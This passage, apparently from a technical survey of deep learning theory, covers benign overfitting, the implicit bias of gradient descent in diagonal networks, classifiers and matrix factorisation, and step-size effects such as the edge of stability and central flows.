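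As before, the minimum-norm solution keeps a fraction $\gamma n/(\gamma n+d)$ of the signal, which is one sixth for $\gamma=100$, $d=50{,}000$ and $n=100$ training examples. It predicts exactly 1 on every training example, but its test error is 0.70, not much better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Multiplying the weights by six restores the signal and reduces the test error to 0.05. The training error rises to 25, because the predictor now outputs 6 on every training example, where the label is 1.

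The difference arises for the same reason as in Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier, which also summed the noise vectors of its training examples. The overshoot did not increase that classifier's training error, because the error depended only on the sign of the output.

The perfect fit needs 500 examples to bring the test error down to about 0.25, while the best combination of training inputs needs about 15. In general, useful prediction begins at around $d/\gamma^2$ examples, here 5, and a perfect fit becomes useful only at around $d/\gamma$, here 500. Ranade and Sahai prove that far inside this range, any combination of training inputs with a small test error must have a large training error, a situation they call benign misfitting. The generalisation gap is negative, and because the training error is large, a bound that adds a safety margin to the training error can never show that the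 test error is small.

In a physical version, an engineer has many noisy sensors of unknown sensitivity. The engineer calibrates them with one reference measurement whose true value is 1, then estimates a new quantity by multiplying each sensor's new reading by its reference reading and averaging the products. The noise in the two readings is independent, so it averages out over many sensors. When the engineer applies the same rule to the reference readings themselves, each sensor's noise is squared and does not average out, so the estimate tends to $1+\sigma^2$ instead of 1.

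Weight decay would make the predictions worse. With 100 examples, the nuisance directions already act like a penalty of $d/n=500$, and the best explicit penalty is $-495$, which cancels nearly all of it. One pass of stochastic gradient descent can have a similar effect to this negative penalty if the learning rate is large. At a rate of 0.0002, one pass brings the test error to about 0.07 and the training error to about 24. Each step corrects the signal by 2%, but it overshoots on the example it uses, where the error changes sign and becomes nine times as large. A second pass returns to the examples with these enlarged errors and makes both the test and training errors worse. With a rate low enough for repeated passes, one pass barely improves on predicting zero.

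These results apply to linear predictors that are not given the signal direction in advance. A predictor that is given it fits both training and test data perfectly, and Ranade and Sahai show that combining the examples nonlinearly also avoids the trade-off. They report that the effect also occurs in a companion study where training and test inputs come from the same Gaussian source. Ordinary deep networks often fit their training data and still predict well, so the model does not describe them directly, but it is a counterexample to the idea that lowering training error always improves prediction.

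### A theory with changing features

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to extend the separation of signal and noise to networks whose features change during training. They consider patterns of error across the whole training set. Let $J_S$ and $J_Q$ contain the derivatives of the training and test outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step changes these outputs through the matrices

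$$K_{SS}=J_SJ_S^\top,\qquad K_{QS}=J_QJ_S^\top .$$

$K_{SS}$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a step on one training example changes the output on another. Both matrices contain $J_S^\top$. If $J_S^\top h=0$ for some pattern of errors $h$, that pattern does not move the weights, so it cannot change any test output. Litman and Guo add up the kernel's effect over all of training. They call the patterns on which training never made progress the reservoir, and the rest the signal channel. They prove that errors in the reservoir have no influence on test outputs, however much the kernel changes.

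The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and a smooth network, which are mild conditions, although the second strictly speaking excludes ReLU. The claim that benign overfitting consists of label noise trapped in the reservoir is harder to defend. Errors in the reservoir never shrink, so a network that ends with zero training error has none there. The reservoir can hold noise that the network has not fitted, but there is no puzzle about why unfitted noise doesn't harm predictions.

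In the linear model with 100 examples and 110 features, the reservoir is empty, and fitted noise causes an error of about 11. Litman and Guo's formula for a fixed kernel gives a positive error from noise when the model fits the training data perfectly. For $n$ examples and $p$ Gaussian features of equal variance, the formula reduces to $n/(p-n-1)$. In their experiment with 20% label noise, the signal channel contained corrupted labels as well as real structure, and test loss rose while training loss vanished.

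A separate argument covers noise that does enter the signal channel. Gradients from a real pattern point the same way in every mini-batch, so their sum grows in proportion to training time $T$. Gradients from noise mostly cancel, leaving a random part that grows like $\sqrt T$ and a steady part smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. The estimate assumes that replacing two training examples hardly changes the relevant gradients, which is doubtful for a network that memorises individual labels. The steady part also keeps growing with $T$, so the argument is more convincing for short training than for the many passes in which networks fit noise.

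In another theorem, Litman and Guo show that, for squared loss, one matrix converts the total change in training outputs exactly into the change in test outputs. In a test, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. The kernel had moved by up to 4.8 times its original size, so the network's features were far from fixed. Litman and Guo do not say which network or data they used. The result is also limited because computing the matrix requires the test inputs and the whole course of training. They construct two networks that behave identically on the training set throughout training but differ on a test input. The theorem therefore describes a completed run but cannot predict from the training data whether a network will generalise.

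The most useful product of the theory may be a change to the optimiser. For each weight, let $\mu$ be the average gradient in a mini-batch of $b$ examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance between examples. A step based on the other examples helps a left-out one, on average, only if

$$\mu^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

so the modified optimiser holds back weights that fail this test. On division modulo 97, a task where networks memorise long before they generalise, a small transformer reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. When Litman and Guo fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, 30% of which they had swapped, its accuracy on clean pairs was 64.1% instead of 56.6%. Agreement between examples thus seems to be a good sign of real structure. But these gains come from suppressing noise on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary training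 does the same.

### What fixed features leave out

All the linear results assume features that are fixed before training. If the target lies along low-variance directions, the minimum-norm solution fits it as it would fit noise, and gradient descent cannot make those directions stronger. A deep network can change its features, but the linear theory does not predict which ones it will learn. These results also do not explain the benefits of depth, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture that deep networks also split into a simple and a spiky component. Nagarajan and Kolter's network, whose decision boundary bulged around each training point, is consistent with this conjecture, but nobody can identify the two components of a deep network from a list of variances.

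Average test error also doesn't measure how vulnerable a predictor is to small adversarial changes, though this is easy to calculate for linear models. In Ranade and Sahai's predictor with 100 examples, scaled up to restore the signal, the leftover nuisance weights have a length of only 0.22 and barely affect the prediction for a random input. But an adversary who knows the weights can change an input in exactly their direction. A change of 2% of the input's length then shifts the prediction by 1, the typical size of the correct output, without changing the correct output. A random change of the same size would shift the prediction by about 0.005.

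Deep image classifiers are also vulnerable to tiny deliberate changes. Arpit and colleagues found that more images became vulnerable as their networks fitted noise. The linear calculation suggests a mechanism for this but cannot show that it operates in deep networks. More data helps in the linear model, but Ranade and Sahai find that a predictor needs more examples to resist such changes than to be accurate on random inputs.

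## Theorems on which solution gradient descent selects

When a linear model has many perfect fits, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the shortest weight vector. Theorists have proved several similar results for models whose output is not a linear function of their weights, such as neural networks, but each result depends on details like the architecture, the loss, the starting point or the optimiser.

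### One equation with many solutions

If the single training input $(1,2)$ from the earlier linear example now has label 2, a model that predicts $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ fits it perfectly whenever $b_1+2b_2=2$. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.4,\,0.8)$, whose absolute values sum to 1.2. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, or $\ell_1$ norm, is $(0,1)$, whose sum is 1. Minimising the $\ell_1$ norm generally favours sparse solutions, in which many coefficients are zero.

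Gradient descent on $b_1$ and $b_2$ from zero finds $(0.4,\,0.8)$. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network, which writes each coefficient as a difference of two squares, $b_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$. It can express exactly the same functions as the original model. All the $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so the coefficients still start at zero. But the slope of the loss with respect to $u_i$ now contains $u_i$ itself, so a weight changes in proportion to its size. With very small steps, the coefficients in the example are at every moment

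$$b_1=2\alpha^2\sinh s,\qquad b_2=2\alpha^2\sinh 2s,$$

where $s$ rises from zero until the example fits. The function $\sinh s$ is close to $s$ when $s$ is small and grows exponentially when $s$ is large. If $\alpha$ is large, a small $s$ is enough, and the coefficients stay close to the ratio of one to two. If $\alpha$ is small, $s$ has to become large, and $b_2$ far outgrows $b_1$ because its exponent is twice as big.

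| Initial weight $\alpha$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| towards zero | 0 | 1 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved a general version for squared loss and infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as gradient flow. If training reaches a perfect fit, that fit has the smallest value of

$$Q_\alpha(b)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{b_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

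For small $z$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, which gives the Euclidean norm when $\alpha$ is large. For large $z$, it grows like $|z|\log|z|$, which gives the $\ell_1$ norm as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Training from large initial weights is an example of the lazy regime, in which a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Small initial weights lead to the rich regime, in which the features change substantially.

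The initial scale $\alpha$ can determine whether the model predicts well. If only $r$ of $d$ features matter, the network needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples when $\alpha$ is very small, but on the order of $d$ when it is large. Ignoring constant factors, with five relevant features out of 10,000, that is about 46 examples for a very small $\alpha$ and 10,000 for a large one. With a few hundred examples, a network trained from large initial weights would therefore fit the data perfectly but predict badly.

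Small initial weights slow training, because the loss is flat where all weights are zero. In some problems, this two-layer network also needs exponentially small initial weights to come close to the $\ell_1$ solution. Diagonal networks with three or more layers can start from much larger weights and come just as close, which may be one benefit of depth. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initialisations lie near the edge of the lazy regime.

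Gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to the initial weights in linear regression, but not in the diagonal network, where the distance from the initial weights gives a different penalty from $Q_\alpha$. Weight decay gives another penalty. In a diagonal network with $D$ layers, a small penalty on the squared weights favours solutions with a small sum of $|b_i|^{2/D}$, which for $D>2$ favours sparsity more strongly than the $\ell_1$ norm does. By contrast, gradient descent on squared loss from tiny weights leads to the $\ell_1$ solution at every depth.

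### Classifiers and their margins

Classification usually uses the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where the score $z=y\,w\cdot x$ is positive if the classifier is right. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, but never to zero. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound. Predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, so theorists study which direction gradient descent converges to.

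Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\text{ for all }i .$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector $\hat w$ gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The theorem requires separable data, a small enough learning rate and a loss whose tail falls exponentially. Unlike in least squares, the final direction does not depend on the starting point.

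The exponential tail explains the result. An example with a high score $z$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-z}$. If two examples have scores of 5 and 6, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 50 and 60, and the first contributes 22,000 times as much. In the end, only the examples closest to the boundary affect its direction.

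The direction converges extremely slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving the error that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. The loss on new data can rise even as the share of mistakes falls, because the growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This is only weak evidence that a growing margin improves predictions, because the held-out error rate fell by just 0.02 percentage points between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when training error was already zero.

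The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a wide margin can guarantee good predictions even with more features than examples. But the maximum-margin classifier may rely on a coincidence in the training data. Suppose the first coordinate of an input is always 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, while the second is 5 or $-5$ at random. If the two training examples happen to be $(1,5)$ and $(-1,-5)$, the maximum-margin weights are proportional to $(1,5)$. A new input $(1,-5)$ then gets a score of $1-25=-24$, which puts it in the wrong class. This classifier errs on half of all new inputs, although the first coordinate alone predicts the class perfectly.

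Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights, $f(x;c\theta)=c^Lf(x;\theta)$. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added in each layer) have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. The margin now needs a correction for the size of the weights:

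$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\,y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}.$$

Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The loss then falls like $1/\big(t(\log t)^{2-2/L}\big)$, and the length of the weight vector grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. Lyu and Li also proved that any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. For a linear classifier, only the largest-margin solution satisfies these conditions, but in a deep network, solutions with a much smaller margin can satisfy them too. For ReLU networks the theorem covers only gradient flow, because the version for finite steps requires a smooth network.

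The theorem concerns the length of the weight vector, and it is generally hard to tell what a short weight vector implies about the function the network computes. The effect is also slow in practice. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the network was also more robust to small changes in its inputs.

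In these results, the limiting direction does not depend on the initial scale, which seems to conflict with the results on initialisation. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reconciles the two for diagonal networks. With a classification loss, training would converge to the rich solution from initial weights of any size if it ran forever. Real training stops, so the solution it reaches depends on both the initial scale and how far the loss has fallen.

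### Filling in a matrix

Matrix completion is a standard test case for networks with several layers. The learner sees some entries of a table and must predict the rest. This is possible if the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, starting from zero, it never changes the unseen ones and predicts zero for all of them. Instead, one can write the table as a product $W=W_2W_1$ and train the two factors, which amounts to training a two-layer network without nonlinear functions.

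Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried this on the related problem of recovering a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank two, which has 1,275 separate entries, from 300 linear measurements. The factors were large enough to represent any rank, yet training from small weights with small steps recovered the matrix well. They conjectured that such training finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a small nuclear norm favours low rank just as a small $\ell_1$ norm favours sparsity. They proved the conjecture only for measurements whose matrices commute, a condition that ordinary matrix completion does not meet.

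Extra layers strengthen the tendency towards low rank. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) completed 100-by-100 matrices of rank five and ten with products of two, three and four matrices. With few observed entries, three or four factors gave much more accurate predictions than two. Their analysis shows that a singular value $\sigma$ of a product of $N$ matrices changes at a rate proportional to

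$$\sigma^{\,2-2/N} .$$

Suppose one singular value of a matrix is ten times as large as another, and the loss has the same gradient with respect to both. If gradient descent trains the matrix directly, the two change equally fast. If it trains the matrix as a product of two factors, the larger changes ten times as fast, and with three factors about 22 times as fast. In the factored cases, large singular values therefore fit the data before small ones have grown much.

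The experiments also cast doubt on the conjecture. When many entries were observed, the trained matrices had close to the smallest possible nuclear norm. When few were observed, they had a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank) than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues suspected that no norm could describe what gradient descent does here.

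### When every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed the suspicion with a two-by-two matrix in which three entries are given:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} w & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any value of the missing entry $w$ fits the observed entries. Every norm of the completed matrix eventually grows with $|w|$, so minimising a norm would keep $w$ within some range, and minimising any of the usual matrix norms would give $w=0$. The determinant of the completed matrix is $-1$ for every $w$.

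Under gradient flow, the determinant of a product of two or more factors cannot change sign if the factors start suitably balanced. Ordinary random initialisation makes it positive half the time. If it starts positive, training must keep $w\,w_{22}>w_{12}w_{21}$ while bringing the given entries $w_{12}$, $w_{21}$ and $w_{22}$ close to 1, 1 and 0. The remaining entry $w$ must therefore grow without limit as $w_{22}$ approaches zero. Once the given entries are within 0.01 of their targets, $w$ must exceed 98 in absolute value. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity. One singular value also goes to infinity and the other to zero, so the matrix approaches rank one.

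This also shows that the selected solution can predict badly. If the true missing entry were 5, the prediction error would grow without limit as training continued. The effect also occurs when the given corner entry is only close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the initial determinant is positive, a perfect fit requires $w\ge100$, which is finite but still far from the value that minimises the norm. In Razin and Cohen's experiments with ordinary gradient descent, $w$ grew as predicted for a while and then levelled off. It grew for longer with more layers, smaller steps and smaller initial weights.

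Razin and Cohen propose low rank as a better description of the solutions gradient descent selects than a small norm. They found a similar tendency in the factorisation of tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. Tensor factorisation corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network, and the thesis *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) includes a theoretical analysis of it. But gradient descent does not always find the lowest rank. Suppose both diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix are known to be 1, and the two factors start as small multiples of the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries then stay at zero, and training ends at the identity matrix, which has rank two. A matrix of four ones fits equally well and has rank one. Finding the lowest rank is computationally hard in the worst case, so one can at most expect gradient descent to search for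 it locally.

### Other optimisers

Even for the equation $b_1+2b_2=2$, different optimisers starting from zero reach different solutions. The gradient is always proportional to $(1,2)$, so gradient descent ends at $(0.4,\,0.8)$. Coordinate descent changes only the coefficient with the steepest slope, so it ends at $(0,1)$. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each coefficient's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. This makes both coefficients move by the same amount, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If Adam converges, it therefore ends at $(2/3,\,2/3)$, the solution whose largest coefficient is as small as possible.

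Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, makes all the singular values of an averaged gradient matrix roughly equal before each step. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the diagonal entries of a matrix, Muon also ends at about $(2/3,\,2/3)$, with two equal singular values, whereas gradient descent ends with one twice as large as the other. Muon therefore spreads the solution more evenly across the two directions, but we can't infer from one matrix and one measurement which solution it selects in a deep network.

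The difference between Adam and gradient descent also appears in classification. On a small two-dimensional data set, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, with or without momentum (which adds a running average of past steps). Adam classified every training example correctly but had not converged to that direction after two million epochs. They also report a 2018 result by Gunasekar and colleagues that the final direction of AdaGrad, which also adapts the step for each weight, can depend on the starting point and the learning rate. A theorem about plain gradient descent therefore may not apply to networks trained with adaptive methods.

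### Estimating the penalty from a trained network

Since proofs exist mainly for simple models, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure implicit regularisation instead. They assume that the final weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the training loss plus some unknown penalty $R$. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)=-\nabla\hat L(\hat\theta).$$

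The right-hand side is easy to compute. One then chooses a family of penalties, such as $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, and finds the coefficients that best match the right-hand side.

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ and training stops early, at $\theta=2$. At that point the negative gradient of the loss is 1 and the gradient of the penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ is $4\lambda$, so minimising the loss plus this penalty gives $\theta=2$ when $\lambda=0.25$. Using the penalty $|\theta|$ instead also gives $\theta=2$. A penalty that reproduces the trained weights therefore may not be the one that best describes the training procedure.

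The method recovered known $\ell_1$ and squared penalties in ReLU networks quite accurately, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. Using ten training runs on different data sets, it also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression. It recovered a known effect of finite step size as well. The method worked less well for dropout. In classifiers trained on MNIST, a single squared penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. When Rudoler and colleagues replaced dropout with the estimated penalty and retrained the networks, they did not recover the original test performance.

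This approach works best for techniques that keep training away from a minimum of the loss. The gradient of a squared loss is zero at any perfect fit, including both $(0.4,\,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$. Matching gradients at the end of training therefore cannot explain why gradient descent reached one rather than the other, and most of the theorems above are about that selection.

### Is there a general measure?

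No known theorem identifies a measure of complexity that deep networks in general minimise. Such a measure would have to account for the initial scale, the loss, the number of layers and the optimiser, since the results above show that changing any of these can change the solution. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review from November, describes the theory of how networks learn as incomplete, as do Simon and colleagues.

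Huang and Deng discuss flatness, or low curvature of the loss around the final weights, as one popular candidate. In its simplest form, flatness cannot be the answer, because two networks that compute the same function can have very different flatness. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the curvature but leaves every prediction the same.

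## Measurements of step size, gradient noise and curvature during training

Many theorems about which solution gradient descent selects assume infinitely small steps. In practice, engineers use steps so large that the weights overshoot and oscillate, which changes the path of training. Researchers can now predict much of this path, but its effect on test error is less clear.

### Why the step size limits the curvature

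Along any one direction near a minimum, the loss looks roughly like $\tfrac12Sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the lowest point and $S$ is the curvature. The slope is $Sx$, so a step with learning rate (or step size) $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta S)\,x_t .$$

At a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the error by $-0.5$, so the weight overshoots but the error halves in size. At a curvature of 25, the factor is $-1.5$, and ten steps make the error nearly 58 times as large. The error shrinks only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. With many weights, the largest curvature in any direction has to stay below this limit. This largest curvature is called the sharpness, and it is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

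Steps that are too large make training diverge on a parabola because its curvature is the same everywhere. In a network the curvature varies, and oscillation can reduce it. A network with weights $u$ and $v$ that predicts $uv$ for an example with label 1 has the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Every pair with $uv=1$ fits perfectly and has sharpness $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 25 at $(5,\,0.2)$. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at $(5,\,0.21)$, the error in $uv$ grows from 0.05 to about 4 in twelve steps. The error then shrinks, and training settles near $(3.57,\,0.28)$, where the sharpness is about 13.

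This happens because each step multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r=uv-1$ is the current error. Large errors therefore make the two weights more equal in size, and a perfect fit is flatter when the weights are more equal.

### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. In most of their networks, sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above that value. They call the rise progressive sharpening and the state that follows the edge of stability.

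In one run, a small network with a step size of 0.01 reached a sharpness of 200. Its weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss jumped about 215 steps later. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, and did not diverge. In another run, the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began to climb towards the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern in eleven architectures trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and in a transformer trained on WikiText. Simon and colleagues include this pattern, along with scaling laws, among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

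Gradient descent would be very slow if its step size $\eta$ were small enough to keep the sharpness below the stability limit of $2/\eta$ throughout training. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for VGG, a standard convolutional network, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Gradient descent would have needed a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to remain stable throughout. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps. In many of their networks, gradient descent followed gradient flow closely until the sharpness reached $2/\eta$ and then took a different path. Theorems about gradient flow may therefore not describe the later part of ordinary training.

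Sharpness rises much less in wide or shallow networks and on easy data sets. With cross-entropy loss, it tends to fall near the end of training, because the loss flattens as the network becomes confident. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This curvature falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$.

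### How oscillation reduces sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form, their equations are

$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\Big(\alpha-\beta\,\frac{x_t^2}{2}\Big).$$

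Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the squared length of the sharpness gradient $\nabla S$.

At first $x$ is tiny, and the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step. Once the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. The oscillation becomes so wide that a parabola no longer describes the loss, and the next term in the expansion adds $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ to the gradient. Since $x$ is squared, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness on both sides of the valley. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall. Once it drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down and the cycle starts again.

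Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent then stays close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. The proof covers only a limited number of steps and one unstable direction. It assumes progressive sharpening, so it explains why sharpness stops rising but not why it rises. In a small perceptron, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, the predicted loss and sharpness closely matched the measured values.

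### Central flows

Several directions are often unstable at once, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore predict only the smoothed path. Over many steps the average of $x$ is zero, but the average of $x^2$ is some positive number $\sigma^2$. For one unstable direction, the averaged weights $w$ follow

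$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big].$$

This equation describes smooth descent with a penalty on sharpness. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ keeps the sharpness at $2/\eta$, so the strength of the penalty does not have to be fitted. That value is $2\alpha/\beta$, the same threshold as in the self-stabilisation equations. When the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. When several directions are unstable, a matrix of variances replaces $\sigma^2$.

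Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow side by side in six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Mamba sequence model, using a subset of CIFAR-10 or an artificial sorting task. The central flow's weights generally stayed close to those of gradient descent, whereas the weights under gradient flow drifted far from them. The central flow also predicted the smoothed training loss, the size of the oscillations and the network's outputs on individual examples. It was less accurate with large step sizes, ReLU units or cross-entropy loss. The derivation is informal, and the tests used small networks because simulating the flow takes a lot of computation.

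The step size thus sets both how fast training moves and how sharp a region the weights can enter. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, keeping the weights out of sharper regions also speeds up training, because this optimiser takes smaller steps where the curvature is high. When the researchers removed the curvature penalty from RMSProp's central flow, the weights moved into sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. Low curvature can therefore help optimisation even if it does not reduce test error.

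### Stability with mini-batches

Random mini-batches make the stability limit stricter. Suppose two training examples share a minimum but have curvatures of 30 and 0. Their average is 15, so full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges. If each step instead uses one example chosen at random, it multiplies the error by $-2$ or 1, and the error grows.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) therefore proposes a different quantity, batch sharpness, the curvature of a mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient. In the example, it is 30 whenever the gradient is not zero. The paper includes a proof that training can be unstable when batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, even if the full-batch sharpness is lower.

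The measurements so far support this only roughly. In an experiment from *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the predicted limit was 200. With batches of 100 examples, batch sharpness was about 183 and full-batch sharpness about 200, compared with 208 under full-batch training. Small batches lowered the sharpness, but batch sharpness was further from the limit than full-batch sharpness was. An oscillating loss is not enough to show that training is at the edge of stability, because mini-batch losses can oscillate for other reasons, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out.

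### Does gradient noise improve predictions?

The idea that gradient noise helps networks generalise became popular after *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) reported that large batches could reduce accuracy on new data by up to 5% and led to sharper minima. It proposed that noise from small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima. But a larger batch also means fewer updates per epoch. Later work, including *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), found that longer training and better settings reduced the disadvantage of moderately large batches.

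The theory is clearer when the noise comes from repeatedly perturbing the labels at random during training. A network cannot memorise these changing labels, unlike the fixed wrong labels in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In the two-weight network, ordinary training stops at any perfect fit because $r$ is zero there. With changing labels, $r$ keeps moving away from zero, so $u^2-v^2$ keeps shrinking and the weights drift towards $(1,1)$, the flattest solution. The mechanism resembles self-stabilisation, except that the oscillation comes from noise instead of instability.

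An experiment in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from networks that fitted all their training data but predicted poorly. Training them with 20% random label flips moved them to flatter solutions. One network then did as well on test data as ordinary mini-batch training, and another, which had started from a deliberately bad solution, came within 1% of it. However, Cohen and colleagues note that theories of this kind apply only in limiting cases, such as very small steps, and only once the loss is near zero.

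In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network needs mini-batch noise to generalise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and gradually changed the procedure until its result matched that of mini-batch training.

| Training procedure | Updates | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
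| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Longer, more stable training closed about nine tenths of the gap. The penalty, taken from an earlier analysis of mini-batch training, applies to the squared length of the gradient on each fixed block of the data. It discourages solutions where large gradients from different blocks cancel. Adding it to mini-batch training raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as expected if mini-batches already have this effect.

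The full-batch runs in the table still used random cropping and flipping of images. To remove that randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for mini-batches on the same copies. Randomness is therefore not necessary for good predictions on CIFAR-10, although the mini-batch side effect that the penalty imitates may still help a little. In their first experiments, adding random noise to the full-batch gradient had not closed the gap with mini-batch training.

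### Do flat solutions predict better?

It is well established that full-batch gradient descent limits sharpness, but this alone does not show that limiting sharpness improves predictions. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that it does in 2021, and the central-flow study did not cover generalisation because the best test results usually need small batches.

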